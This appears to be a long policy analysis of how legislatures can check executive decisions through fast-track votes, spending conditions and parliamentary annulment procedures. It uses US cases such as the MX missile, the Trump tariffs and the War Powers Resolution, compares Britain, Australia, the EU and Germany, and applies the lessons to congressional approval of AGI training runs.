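Without waiting for Congress to act, President Trump ordered agencies in February 2025 to prepare for large staff cuts, and his budget and personnel offices then told them to draw up reorganisation plans. The administration relied on agency heads' existing authority to organise and staff their agencies within the law.

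Unions, charities and local governments sued. In May, Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, blocked the cuts at about twenty agencies in *AFGE v. Trump*. She reasoned that a president could not begin a reorganisation on that scale without Congress, and cited the long history of presidents asking for permission. On 8 July the Supreme Court suspended her order while the case continued. It thought the government was likely to succeed in showing that the president's instructions were lawful, but expressed no view on any agency's plan.

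Six days later, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Court let the Education Department go ahead with dismissing well over a thousand employees. A lower court had found that the cuts would leave the department unable to carry out duties Congress had given it. The majority gave no reasons, and three justices dissented. In November 2025 the department announced agreements under which four other departments would help run many of its programmes. Moving work between departments was one of the main uses of the old reorganisation plans.

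Both Supreme Court orders were temporary, and neither decided how far a president can reorganise agencies by himself. But they let the administration make changes before any final ruling. Those changes may be hard to reverse, because dismissed employees find other jobs and a court cannot easily reassemble an office later.

The lapse of the reorganisation authority did not stop Trump, because the 1984 act sets out how a plan can take effect but does not expressly forbid a president from getting a similar result under other laws. The proposed-lease draft starts with a ban, so a president who wanted to lease a harbour without Congress would have to argue that the ban was invalid, rather than find an older statute that seemed to allow the lease.

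## Expedited procedures for votes on executive actions

Congress can approve or disapprove an executive action only by voting, but most measures never reach a vote. Suppose the president proposes a harbour lease that 300 representatives and 55 senators oppose, and the harbour statute gives Congress sixty days to enact a joint resolution of disapproval. If a committee or the Speaker ignores the resolution, or the 55 senators cannot find the five more votes they need to end a filibuster, the lease still takes effect after sixty days.

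An expedited procedure, or fast track, is a set of rules that forces a timely vote on a measure and limits delay by leaders, committees or filibuster. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003) stresses that these rules give the two chambers a chance to decide whether a measure should become law, but do not guarantee that it will.

### The parts of a fast track

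A fast track begins with a trigger, the executive act that makes the special rules available. The trigger is usually a notice or report to Congress. For the harbour lease, it could be the president's submission of the text.

The statute then defines which measures qualify, often by prescribing their exact words. The Trade Act of 1974, for example, sets out a one-sentence resolution with blanks for the name of a country and a date. Prescribing the text keeps members from attaching other business to an expedited measure. Even when the statute prescribes no text, a measure can lose its expedited status if members add unrelated language. In 2019 the House added language about anti-Semitism to a resolution withdrawing American forces from the war in Yemen. *War Powers Resolution* (Greene, 2023) cites press reports that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found the addition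 too unrelated for the resolution to keep that status. The Senate passed its own resolution instead, and the House had to vote again.

Some statutes also name the committee that receives the resolution and require someone to introduce it. The introduction requirement probably matters more for approvals than for disapprovals, since an unpopular decision usually has an opponent willing to sponsor a resolution.

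Expedited procedures give the committee a deadline for reporting a measure. If the committee misses the deadline, the measure goes to the full chamber, either automatically or on a motion to discharge the committee. Two trade bills in the late 1990s omitted this step. They limited debate and banned amendments for certain resolutions, but only after a committee had chosen to report them. The Congressional Research Service thought the omission was very likely deliberate, because the committees wanted quick votes on resolutions they liked and a veto over the rest.

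Once the committee has finished, a member can move to take up the measure. This motion is privileged, so it does not depend on the leaders' schedule. In the Senate it is usually not debatable, so senators cannot filibuster it. A limit on debate then prevents a filibuster of the measure itself.

A ban on amendments prevents opponents from changing a measure so much that its supporters abandon it, or from causing the two chambers to pass different texts. But it also prevents members from improving a crude resolution. The Senate's expedited procedure for measures to withdraw troops allows amendments, and in 2018 senators worried that their colleagues would use it to force votes on unrelated subjects. They decided, 96 to 3, that amendments must be relevant to the measure.

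The last part of an expedited procedure links the two chambers: when one passes a resolution, the other takes up that resolution or substitutes it for its own version. Without this link, each chamber can pass its own resolution with identical text, and neither is enacted.

The most complete fast-track procedures also set a deadline for the final vote. Under the Trade Act's procedure for bills that implement trade agreements, each chamber must vote by the fifteenth day of session after its committees finish. The Congressional Research Service warns that leaving out any of the other parts can create significant opportunities for delay. But each part also takes some power from committees, leaders or individual members, which helps explain why Congress provides fast tracks for only a few kinds of measure.

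### One resolution under section 601(b)

Section 601(b) of *Public Law 94-329* (1976), the arms export law, contains one of the most widely used expedited procedures. It applies only in the Senate, and only when another statute adopts it. Congress has used it for resolutions on arms sales, human rights and, in modified form, war.

Suppose the president notifies Congress of a missile sale to a country that is not among the few allies whose sales have shorter deadlines. The same day, a senator introduces a joint resolution to block the sale, and 52 senators support it. The resolution goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair favours the sale and does nothing.

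After ten calendar days, any senator who favours the resolution can move to discharge the committee. Senators debate the motion for at most an hour and cannot amend it. The motion passes 52 to 48. A supporter then moves to take up the resolution, and the Senate agrees by the same margin without debate. Up to ten hours of debate follow, split equally between the two party leaders or their designees. The Senate can vote to shorten this time, but no one can amend the resolution or send it back to committee. The resolution passes 52 to 48.

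The Senate could finish these steps within two weeks of the notice, leaving about half of the thirty-day waiting period. As the Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Senate Procedures for Considering Human Rights and Security Assistance Resolutions* (2024) notes, every vote needs only a simple majority. Under ordinary rules, the 52 senators would have been eight votes short of ending a filibuster. But their success does not bring the resolution to a vote in the House, where section 601(b) has no effect.

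The fast track also does not guarantee a vote on the sale itself. If 52 senators supported the sale, they could defeat the motion to discharge and never vote on the resolution. Greene therefore describes the War Powers Resolution as giving members a vote on a measure or, more often, "in relation to" it. A procedural vote still puts senators on record, but they can say afterwards that it concerned only procedure.

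Supporters can also introduce another resolution after one fails. After the Iran war began in February 2026, senators used the modified version of section 601(b) for a series of joint resolutions ordering a withdrawal. The first seven failed. On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to discharge the committee from the next one, according to Anderson. Senator Cory Booker described the effort as "chipping away" in Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026).

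### The mismatch in the War Powers Resolution

The chambers have different fast tracks for ordering troops home:

| Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution | Fast track | Fast track |
| Joint resolution | Ordinary rules | Fast track |

The mismatch between the House and Senate procedures dates from the months after *Chadha*. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 had set expedited procedures for concurrent resolutions in both chambers, giving each committee fifteen days to report and each chamber three more to vote. In 1983 the Senate wanted to replace the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution. Clement Zablocki, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reportedly opposed the change. The two chambers compromised by keeping the old procedure and adding one for joint resolutions in the Senate alone.

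As a result, opponents of a war choose different measures in each chamber. House opponents of the Iran war relied on concurrent resolutions because only these let them force a vote against the wishes of Republican leaders. Senate opponents preferred joint resolutions, which could become law, but the Speaker could have indefinitely delayed a House vote on any that the Senate passed. The concurrent resolution that both chambers adopted in June 2026 was the only order to withdraw that had a fast track in both, and the president treated it as having no force.

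The lack of a fast track for joint resolutions in the House matters less when House leaders favour withdrawing forces, because they can schedule a vote themselves, as they did over Yemen in 2019. It matters most when the president's party controls the House. Congress could fix this by giving joint resolutions the same fast track in both chambers.

### The House stops the calendar

Either chamber can set aside even a complete fast track, because the Constitution lets each one "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". Although the president signs the statute that creates a fast track, each chamber can change the part that governs its own proceedings without the agreement of the other chamber or the president, a power expressly recognized in section 601(b). In the Congressional Research Service's words, a chamber may "enforce, amend, waive, suspend, ignore, or even repeal" these rules, and courts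 will not enforce them.

The House used this freedom to protect President Trump's tariffs. Under the National Emergencies Act, Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes deadlines that let a simple majority in each chamber bring a resolution to a final vote. A committee has fifteen calendar days to report the resolution, and the chamber then has three more to vote on it.

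In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over drugs crossing the Canadian border and used it to impose tariffs on Canada. In March the House adopted *H.Res. 211*, which mainly set the terms of debate for a spending bill. Its last section provided that no day for the rest of that year's session would "constitute a calendar day" for a resolution ending an emergency declared on 1 February, so the committee's fifteen-day deadline for reporting such a resolution could not expire during that session.

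House Republicans again used rules to block votes, this time on Trump's worldwide tariffs, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026). A rule adopted in April 2025 blocked the votes through September, and another adopted in September extended the block to 31 January 2026. The Senate passed a resolution against the Canadian tariffs in April 2025, but the House did not take it up.

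On 10 February 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson tried to stop the calendar again, until 31 July, with a provision in a rule that would also bring unrelated bills to the floor. Representative Tom McClintock disliked the tariffs but voted for the rule because he thought the House should wait for a pending Supreme Court decision. Johnson won over some doubters during a seven-hour delay, but the House rejected the rule 217 to 214, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Three Republicans, Kevin Kiley, Don Bacon and Thomas Massie, voted against it.

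The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, according to Fortune's *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026). The two chambers had now passed different resolutions, and Trump could have vetoed either. In the end it was the Supreme Court that ruled that the emergency law did not authorise tariffs.

The House had avoided a vote for eleven months, although the act requires Congress to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue. The end of the Covid emergency suggests that such votes can matter. Congress used the same act to end it, as Kiley recalled in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Legislative Calendar Days* (2026). President Biden at first opposed the resolution but signed it after it won broad support from both parties in the House.

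### Who decides whether the trigger has been met

A chamber can also apply a fast track to actions it may not have been meant to cover. The Congressional Review Act's fast track applies only to a "rule". In late February 2025 Trump's Environmental Protection Agency submitted three Biden administration waivers to Congress as rules. The waivers let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government's.

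Members asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the waivers were rules. GAO replied on 6 March in *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025), a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record (2025). It had concluded in 2023 that a similar waiver was an order, which the act does not cover, and it said the same analysis would apply to all three waivers. In April the Senate parliamentarian also found that the waivers were not rules, according to Democrats cited in *Senate parliamentarian rules against GOP on California waivers* (Cama and Brugger, 2025). If the waivers were not rules, senators needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster of the resolutions.

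Republicans disputed the GAO's role. The White House budget office argued in its *CA Waiver Letter to GAO* (2025) that the act gives the GAO no power "to decide what a rule is", quoting the GAO's own past testimony. A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation added that the GAO's letter offered only "observations" and did not claim to bind Congress or the parliamentarian. Senator Shelley Moore Capito told Axios in *GOP may seek California reg repeal* (2025) that anything an agency sends to Congress as a rule is a rule.

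Republicans were right that the GAO could not bind the Senate. But Capito's test would let a new administration open the fast track for almost any of its predecessor's decisions by submitting them to Congress as rules. The GAO normally rules on actions that agencies have not submitted, so that those actions do not escape review. Later in 2025, Republicans relied on such findings to overturn federal land plans, although they had rejected the GAO's judgement when it would have denied them the fast track.

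The House passed the resolution against California's clean-car waiver on 1 May 2025 by 246 votes to 164, with 35 Democrats in favour, according to Axios' *GOP pushes pedal on California waiver* (2025). Later that month the Senate disapproved all three California waivers without first needing 60 votes to end debate. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Republicans Whittle Away Filibuster Protections* treats this as a weakening of the filibuster.

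In practice, a majority of the Senate decides whether the trigger has been met. A majority that can read "rule" broadly can also read it narrowly and deny the fast track to an action that the act was meant to cover. Congress can reduce this risk by choosing a trigger that needs little interpretation. For example, whether the president has submitted a harbour lease is much harder to dispute than whether a waiver is a rule.

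### The cost of changing the rules

Defenders of fast tracks can reply that a chamber at least has to change its rules in public and accept some consequences. The February 2026 House vote supports this argument. Several Republicans objected to voting a third time to weaken their own authority. Kiley normally voted for rules of this kind, because the House cannot conduct business without them, but he would not "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day". The defeat also held up the unrelated bills. Senators are often reluctant to bypass the parliamentarian because the next majority can use the precedent against them.

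These deterrents matter, but they did not prevent the House from stopping the calendar in 2025 or the Senate from overturning the waivers. House leaders also weakened them by attaching the provision to other business, so members could say they were voting to fund the government. The tariffs gave members an unusual chance to change their minds, because they lasted long enough for Johnson to need a third vote to keep the calendar stopped. Leaders would need only one vote to stop the calendar for a thirty-day review of an arms sale or of a decision to release an AI model.

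If the harbour lease needed Congress's approval, it would fail without a vote. The president's allies could not save it by stopping the calendar, but his opponents could stop the calendar to block it, even if most members supported the lease. A fast track for disapproval mainly protects members who want to stop the executive, while a fast track for approval mainly protects the executive from a committee or chamber that would rather not vote.

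## Spending conditions in place of a veto

Congress can also stop an executive decision by withholding the money for it. The Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". The president can veto an appropriations bill, but that leaves him without the money, so Congress prevails if nothing passes, as it does with an approval requirement.

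An appropriations condition is a legal limit on what public money may be spent on, or when. It can restrict even decisions that seem to cost nothing. A harbour lease brings money in, but the officials who negotiate and draft it are paid with public money. If Congress barred the use of any funds to prepare or sign harbour leases, those officials could not lawfully work on one.

### The Antideficiency Act

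The Antideficiency Act, a group of statutes dating to 1870, enforces Congress's control of spending. Agencies used to spend a year's money in a few months and then ask for more, which left Congress to choose between paying and letting the work stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act now forbids federal officers and employees to spend more than an appropriation makes available, or to commit the government to pay before Congress has provided the money. Officials who break it can lose their jobs, and those who do so wilfully can face up to two years in prison.

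The Justice Department accepts that an agency can violate the Antideficiency Act by spending against a condition, even if it stays within its total budget. But the department counts only conditions in the law that supplied the money, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also counts conditions in other statutes. Spending that breaks a condition in another statute is illegal on either view, but whether the Antideficiency Act's penalties apply may depend on which office is right. Congress can avoid the dispute by putting the condition in the appropriations act.

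The threat of prison is fairly remote. Prosecutors have never charged anyone under the act, according to *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* (Kogan 2025). Spending conditions work mainly because officials and their lawyers are used to obeying them.

### Which conditions are enforceable

Congress used three types of condition in its defence authorisation law for fiscal year 1985, according to the bill summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 634*. A fourth type, which depends on a committee, is much older. In 1867, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress made payments for White House repairs depend on a joint committee's approval of the accounts.

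| Condition | Example | What releases the money | Enforceable after *Chadha*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Binary chemical weapons, 1984 | A new law | Yes |
| Ban until a report or certification | Anti-satellite weapon tests, 1984 | The president's certification, then 15 days | Yes |
| Ban until a joint resolution | MX missiles, 1984 | A vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or an override | Yes |
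| Ban until a committee agrees | White House repairs, 1867 | The committee's approval | No |

A spending ban that ends when the executive submits a report gives Congress information and time, but the executive can end it without Congress's approval. To end the ban on anti-satellite tests, the president had to certify, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union. A president who wanted the tests would probably have found a way to make that certification.

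Spending conditions that depend on committee action are unconstitutional for the same reason as other committee vetoes. In July 1984, the Justice Department (1984) objected to such a condition in an energy and water spending bill because it would let committees affect the Secretary of the Army's legal rights. The department wanted the Army Corps of Engineers' chief lawyer to know about the objection.

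A spending condition that requires a joint resolution gives Congress the most control over a single decision without banning it. It is also easier to defend than most approval requirements, because the president has no power to spend money that Congress has not made available. Critics of those other requirements say they let one chamber block a power that the executive already has.

### The MX missile

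President Reagan wanted to put 100 MX nuclear missiles, each with ten warheads, in existing silos in Nebraska and Wyoming. Critics thought a Soviet first strike would destroy them there. In May 1983, a month before *Chadha*, the House voted 239 to 186 and the Senate 59 to 39 for resolutions releasing $625 million for the programme, according to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

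The following year Congress could not settle whether to buy more, so it put off the decision until the spring of 1985. Section 110 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-525* (1984) allowed up to $2.5 billion for the MX, including no more than 21 additional missiles. But it provided that none of this money "may be obligated for the procurement of additional operational MX missiles unless" three things happened:

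1. After 1 March 1985, the president sent Congress a report stating that more missiles were in the national security interest and consistent with arms control policy. The report also had to cover where to base them and how they would affect the vulnerability of the country's land-based missiles.
2. Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the spending.
3. Congress enacted a second joint resolution under that year's defence appropriations law.

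To "obligate" money is to commit the government to paying it, for example by signing a contract. The Air Force therefore could not order the missiles before getting approval. Congress exempted $1 billion for spare parts, advance purchases of parts and materials, keeping the contractors in business, and deploying 21 missiles it had already funded. The other $1.5 billion depended on the votes.

Congress required two resolutions because it normally authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, and different committees handle each. The law also put the first resolution on a fast track in both chambers, limiting committees to 15 days and debate to ten hours. Supporters could therefore count on a vote, even though the Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, led the campaign against the missile.

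The Senate passed the first resolution on 19 March by 55 votes to 45, with ten Democrats in favour and eight Republicans against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45*. It then passed the second. The House approved the first by 219 to 213 on 26 March, according to Voteview. It approved the second by 217 to 210 two days later, which allowed Reagan to buy the 21 missiles.

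These votes were binding because either chamber could have stopped the purchase by a simple majority. If three House supporters of the missile had changed sides on 26 March, the vote would have tied at 216 and the resolution would have failed. Under a disapproval procedure, the 213 opponents would have needed 75 more votes in the House alone to override Reagan's veto. The votes also concerned a single executive decision, the purchase of 21 missiles, and did not require Congress to settle its whole nuclear policy.

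Reagan won partly because he controlled the timing. The vote depended on his report, and he arranged for it to coincide with the start of arms talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. He then argued that rejecting the missile would undercut his negotiators, and several Democrats who opposed the MX voted for it on that ground. Republican sources said undecided Republican senators were warned that Reagan would not campaign for them if they voted no. He also brought his chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, home for a day to lobby the House. O'Neill thought Kampelman's lobbying won over half a dozen Democrats and decided the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985).

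A president seeking approval for an AGI training run could make much the same argument, that refusal would help a rival country. Congress could limit this advantage by setting the vote date itself.

The administration's support did not last. It had planned to request 48 more missiles in the next budget but had cut that to 21 by May, according to Hecht (1985), in *Congressional Record, Volume 131, Number 69, May 23, 1985*. The Senate then voted 78 to 20 to limit deployment to 50, half of what Reagan wanted, as the Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* reported. Worries about the budget deficit encouraged this limit, and the close votes in March may have as well.

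### Bills that have to pass

A president who dislikes a condition often signs the bill anyway because he needs the rest of it. In February 2026 one law provided $839.2 billion for defence, along with money for other departments. President Trump would have had to veto the entire bill to reject a condition on a single project. The final House vote was 217 to 214. When margins are this narrow, small groups of members can insist on adding or dropping a condition.

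The risk of a shutdown also puts pressure on Congress. Until 1980, agencies mostly kept working when their appropriations ran out. That year the Attorney General and the Comptroller General separately concluded that the Antideficiency Act required most work to stop. A dispute over one condition can now close much of the government, and voters may blame the members who insisted on it. The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 42 days. A president who is more willing than Congress to endure a shutdown can get the condition removed.

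Delay can still help opponents of a new project. When Congress cannot agree on full-year funding, it usually temporarily extends the previous year's funding and its conditions. The extension that ended the 2025 shutdown barred the Defense Department from using the new money to start research programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). A similar clause would delay an AGI project that had not begun, but one already under way could continue.

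### The White House science office and China

Sometimes a president signs a spending condition into law and his lawyers then advise officials to ignore part of it. In April 2011 President Obama signed a law that barred the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy from using its funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law authorised the activity. The next month the office's director, John Holdren, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials, and his office gave a dinner for the visitors. The office put the total cost at about $3,500, including nine employees' time.

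The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) defended most of this work. It argued that the president alone decides when, how and through whom the country conducts diplomacy. The department said Congress can refuse to appropriate money but cannot use a spending condition to control a presidential power it could not control directly. It argued that this protection also covered preparation, travel, translation, meals and small gifts, as long as Congress had funded such things in general.

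The department treated the unconstitutional uses of the condition as severed and the rest as valid. For example, Congress could refuse to pay for the office to meet American businesses about reaching energy targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China.

GAO reached the opposite result in October 2011. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, explained GAO's reasoning to a House subcommittee. The office had plainly done what the law prohibited, so it had no money available for the talks and had violated the Antideficiency Act. GAO declined to consider whether the condition was constitutional, saying that this was a question for the courts and that it would apply the law as written until a court ruled otherwise.

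Neither opinion therefore rebuts the other, and GAO knew of no court that had reviewed the condition. Holdren followed the Justice Department's advice. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the condition, chaired the subcommittee that funded Holdren's office. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* reported that the office's next budget might be cut because of the talks.

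The department's argument is strong for conversations with foreign ministers but much weaker for buying or building something. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, and limits army appropriations to two years. An AGI project might involve both congressional and presidential powers. Congress has a good claim to control the money for building a model. The president would have a stronger, though still contestable, claim if he argued that a condition on using the model during a war interfered with his command of the armed forces.

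### Money from elsewhere

The executive may also look for money that a condition does not cover. Congress often lets agencies transfer some money between accounts. For the 2025 fiscal year, the Defense Department could move up to $8 billion this way.

Money from earlier years is a bigger gap. The department began the 2026 fiscal year with $382.4 billion that it had not yet committed and could still use for the purposes Congress had set. A separate law in July 2025 had provided $156.2 billion for defence, available until the end of the 2029 fiscal year. A condition on "funds made available by this act" would not apply to any of that money. Congress would have to write the condition to cover funds from "this or any other act".

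Multiyear contracts create a related problem because they can make it expensive for Congress to withdraw funding. The 1984 defence law allowed the Navy to sign such contracts for helicopters. If Congress later withheld the money, the Navy had to cancel the contract and pay the cancellation costs. The multiyear contracting authority that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed for AGI could have the same effect.

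The Trump administration went further during the 2025 shutdown. The usual appropriation for military pay had expired on 30 September, and soldiers were due to be paid on 15 October. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon preparing to pull $8 billion from ‘unobligated’ R&D coffers* (2025) reported that the Defense Department planned to use leftover research and development money. *Pentagon transfers $8B in R&D funds to pay troops amid government shutdown* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the department confirmed on 15 October that it had paid the troops. The department had identified about $8 billion for the purpose but may have spent a different amount.

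When Congress provides a specific fund for an expense, an agency ordinarily cannot pay for it from a more general one. The White House argued in talking points that this rule no longer applied because the specific fund had lapsed, an argument the Congressional Research Service calls apparently novel. The White House also argued that research money had a logical connection to troops' pay, because troops who cannot meet basic household needs cannot make good use of new technology.

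Kogan, who advised the White House budget director under President Biden, calls the payments "patently illegal". He points out that the department spent the research money directly on something Congress had not provided it for, because money moved into the expired pay account would have become unusable. The payments were therefore not a transfer, though many people described them as one. Kogan is a partisan critic, but his reasoning on this point is persuasive. A connection as loose as the one between research and household bills could justify spending research money on almost anything soldiers need.

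Few people could have challenged the payments. Roll Call's *Trump directs Pentagon to shift funds to make payroll for troops* (2025) noted that private parties generally cannot sue over Antideficiency Act violations, and that critics were unlikely to try to stop soldiers from being paid. Kogan thinks someone who would definitely have received the diverted money might be able to sue.

The episode suggests that Congress should expressly forbid what it wants to prevent, not merely leave it unfunded. The White House argued that no law specifically barred the use of research money for pay. A similar argument would be harder to make if Congress had written that no funds from any source could be used for a particular training run, because an agency may not spend an appropriation on something that another law prohibits. A president could still defy the ban, but he would need a constitutional argument,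 not just a broad reading of an existing appropriation.

### Computers that belong to private companies

Withholding $1.5 billion would have stopped production of MX missiles because no company was going to build them at its own expense. AI companies, by contrast, already own large computing centres and train models with their own money. The Antideficiency Act binds federal and District of Columbia officials, not companies. If the government were paying a company for a training run, a funding ban would stop the payments, but the company could continue the run at its own expense.

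The company might then offer the finished model to the government for free. The Antideficiency Act bars agencies from accepting most voluntary services, because volunteers used to ask Congress for payment afterwards. But the Justice Department reads the Act as allowing free services when a later claim for payment is unlikely. A company that expected other benefits, such as influence or future contracts, might waive payment. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid officials from paying for, accepting or using the model.

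A broad ban could still limit the government's part in a private project. Holdren's $3,500 included staff time, which shows that a condition can apply to even small amounts of public money. Congress could bar officials from using their paid time to direct a training run, supply it with government data or connect the model to government systems. But a ban on all participation would also keep government safety testers away while the company continued training, so Congress would have to exempt testing and inspection.

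A funding condition can therefore control a national AGI project only to the extent that the project needs the government's money, staff or property. To stop a company that needs none of these, Congress would have to prohibit the training run or deployment directly.

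## Approval and annulment by parliaments outside the United States

In Britain, Australia and Germany, a single chamber can stop certain executive actions by its vote alone. *Chadha* forbids this in the United States because the Constitution lets Congress change people's legal rights only through a measure that both houses pass and present to the president. The British Parliament is not bound by such a rule. It can pass any law, and the courts cannot strike down an Act, so an Act could, for example, give the House of Commons the legal power to cancel harbour leases by a vote.

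Australia and Germany have written constitutions and courts that enforce them, but neither has a separately elected president who can veto laws on policy grounds. As in Britain, the head of government stays in office only with the support of the lower chamber. The majority that could block an executive decision therefore usually belongs to the governing party or coalition.

### Britain's three procedures

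British ministers make much of the country's detailed law through statutory instruments, which are regulations and orders issued under powers granted by an Act of Parliament. The Act also specifies Parliament's role in each instrument, usually by assigning one of three procedures. The counts, from Matthew England's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (2024), cover November 2023 to 8 May 2024.

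| Procedure | If neither House votes | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The instrument stands | 282 |
| Affirmative | The instrument cannot become law | 136 |
| Made affirmative | The instrument takes effect at once but lapses, usually after 28 or 40 days | 7 |

Ministers put 459 instruments before Parliament in that period, including some under other procedures. Nearly a third were affirmative, slightly more than the usual quarter reported in the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. Until 2015 ministers made 3,000 to 3,500 instruments a year, and Parliament scrutinised about 1,200 of them, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's 2018 report *The Legislative Process*. The pace has since slowed. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks the drafting, examined 1,324 in the whole 2024–26 session, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory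 Instruments*.

Under the negative procedure, a minister normally signs the instrument before sending it to Parliament. If either House annuls it within 40 days, not counting long breaks, the government must revoke it. But most of these instruments are in force well before the deadline. Fox (2016), in *Reflections on the Strathclyde Review*, found that 429 of 588 instruments would take effect within the 40 days. Annulment does not undo what officials have already done under an instrument, so the procedure is a poor check on irreversible actions.

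The affirmative procedure requires a vote of both Houses, or of the Commons alone on financial matters. In emergencies, ministers can use the made-affirmative procedure, as they did for the coronavirus lockdowns. It lets a minister act before Parliament votes, much as a president can declare an emergency to speed up an arms sale. But the minister, unlike the president, must win a vote within weeks to keep the measure in force. That requirement constrains a lockdown, though it would do little about an action that ministers could finish in a day.

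### Why British governments almost never lose

The UK Parliament rejected 16 of more than 169,000 instruments after 1950, according to Hansard Society figures that the Constitution Committee cited in 2018. The Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, an order on paraffin prices. It last refused to approve an affirmative instrument in 1978, when the Labour government had no majority. The Lords last annulled a negative instrument in 2000. Their last outright refusal to approve an affirmative one seems to have been of a legal aid order in December 2012. The Institute for Government dates it to 2015, but the Lords voted then to delay cuts to tax credits, not to reject them outright. In February 2026 a motion in the Lords to reject regulations on protests at key infrastructure lost by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026).

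The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, calls the risk of rejection "negligible" in its *Delegated Legislation Review*. It puts much of the blame on the government's control of the Commons timetable. Any member can propose an annulment, but the government does not have to find time for a debate. The society's *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system* describes two contested instruments whose deadlines passed in March 2023 without a Commons debate. One blocked a Scottish bill on gender recognition, so it was a specific executive decision rather than a general rule.

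An affirmative instrument does get a debate, usually in a temporary committee of 16 to 18 members whom the party managers in effect choose. The committee has up to 90 minutes and typically agrees only that it has "considered" the instrument. The full Commons then votes without further debate. With rare exceptions, neither House can amend the text. The Constitution Committee concluded that without a genuine risk of defeat Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping".

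A count of defeats misses the instruments that ministers revise or withdraw beforehand. Fox found that ministers had withdrawn 16 in the session up to January 2016, either because of defects or because they could not win the vote, but she does not say how many they withdrew for each reason. In Matthew England's figures, ministers withdrew only seven of 459 instruments and brought six of those back, which looks more like correcting mistakes than giving way to Parliament. Ministers probably do revise or withdraw some controversial instruments to avoid defeat, but that does not show that Parliament has much influence over the rest.

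In 2015 the House of Lords, which the government does not control, voted to postpone cuts to tax credits until the government had a plan to protect the people affected. Ministers eventually abandoned the cuts, but the government also commissioned a review of the Lords' powers. The *Strathclyde Review* (Strathclyde, 2015) recommended letting the Commons overrule the Lords on statutory instruments. The government did not legislate for this, but the Lords, as an unelected chamber, still have good reason to use their veto rarely, because using it could lead to its removal.

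### Australia's default against delay

Either chamber of the Australian Parliament can repeal a legislative instrument by disallowing it. Any member has 15 sitting days after the government presents the instrument to give notice of a motion to disallow it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Senate disallowable instruments list*. If the chamber has not disposed of the motion within another 15 sitting days, the instrument is automatically disallowed.

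Under this rule, US House leaders could not have protected President Trump's tariffs by blocking a vote, as they did, because blocking it would have ended the tariffs. The Australian process also makes it hard for senators to drop a motion through a quiet deal. A senator must announce plans to withdraw a motion, and according to the Senate's guide to disallowance, another senator can then take it over even if the first 15 days have passed.

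Australian governments rarely have a majority in the Senate, which voters elect by proportional representation, so the veto is a real threat. In December 2013 the Senate disallowed regulations that had brought back temporary visas for refugees, and the government needed a new law a year later to restore the visas. For six months after a chamber disallows an instrument, ministers need that chamber's agreement to make one that is the same in substance.

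Exemptions are the weak point of disallowance. In 2020, 17.4 per cent of delegated legislation was exempt, according to the Accountability Round Table's *Section 2. Accountability Mechanisms*. Some exemptions are in Acts, but the executive sets others by its own regulation, the *Legislation (Exemptions and Other Matters) Regulation 2015*.

### The European Parliament's objections

EU laws often let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in or update details through "delegated acts". Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, such a law can provide that a delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of national ministers objects within a set period, often two months. It can also let either body revoke the delegation, whereas Congress could revoke one only by passing a new law.

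The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to Commission rules, so staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. In July 2022, 278 members voted to object to rules that classed some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable. The objection failed because it needed 353 votes. An objection succeeded in 2016, when the Parliament rejected rules on information for small investors by 602 votes to 4, and the Commission had to revise them.

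The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses this procedure when the Commission changes the amount of training computation above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The Parliament can therefore object to a new threshold, but it does not vote on whether a company may train a particular model.

### Germany's consent to each deployment

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, votes on individual military operations, some of them urgent or secret. These votes are the closest foreign parallel to a vote on whether to start a training run or deploy an AI model.

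On 12 July 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution obliges the government to get the Bundestag's consent, in principle beforehand, to any deployment of armed forces. In 2009 it added that European integration could not take this power away, as a commission at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, recounts in *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*. This is nearly the opposite of *Chadha*, since the German executive needs one chamber's vote to send troops.

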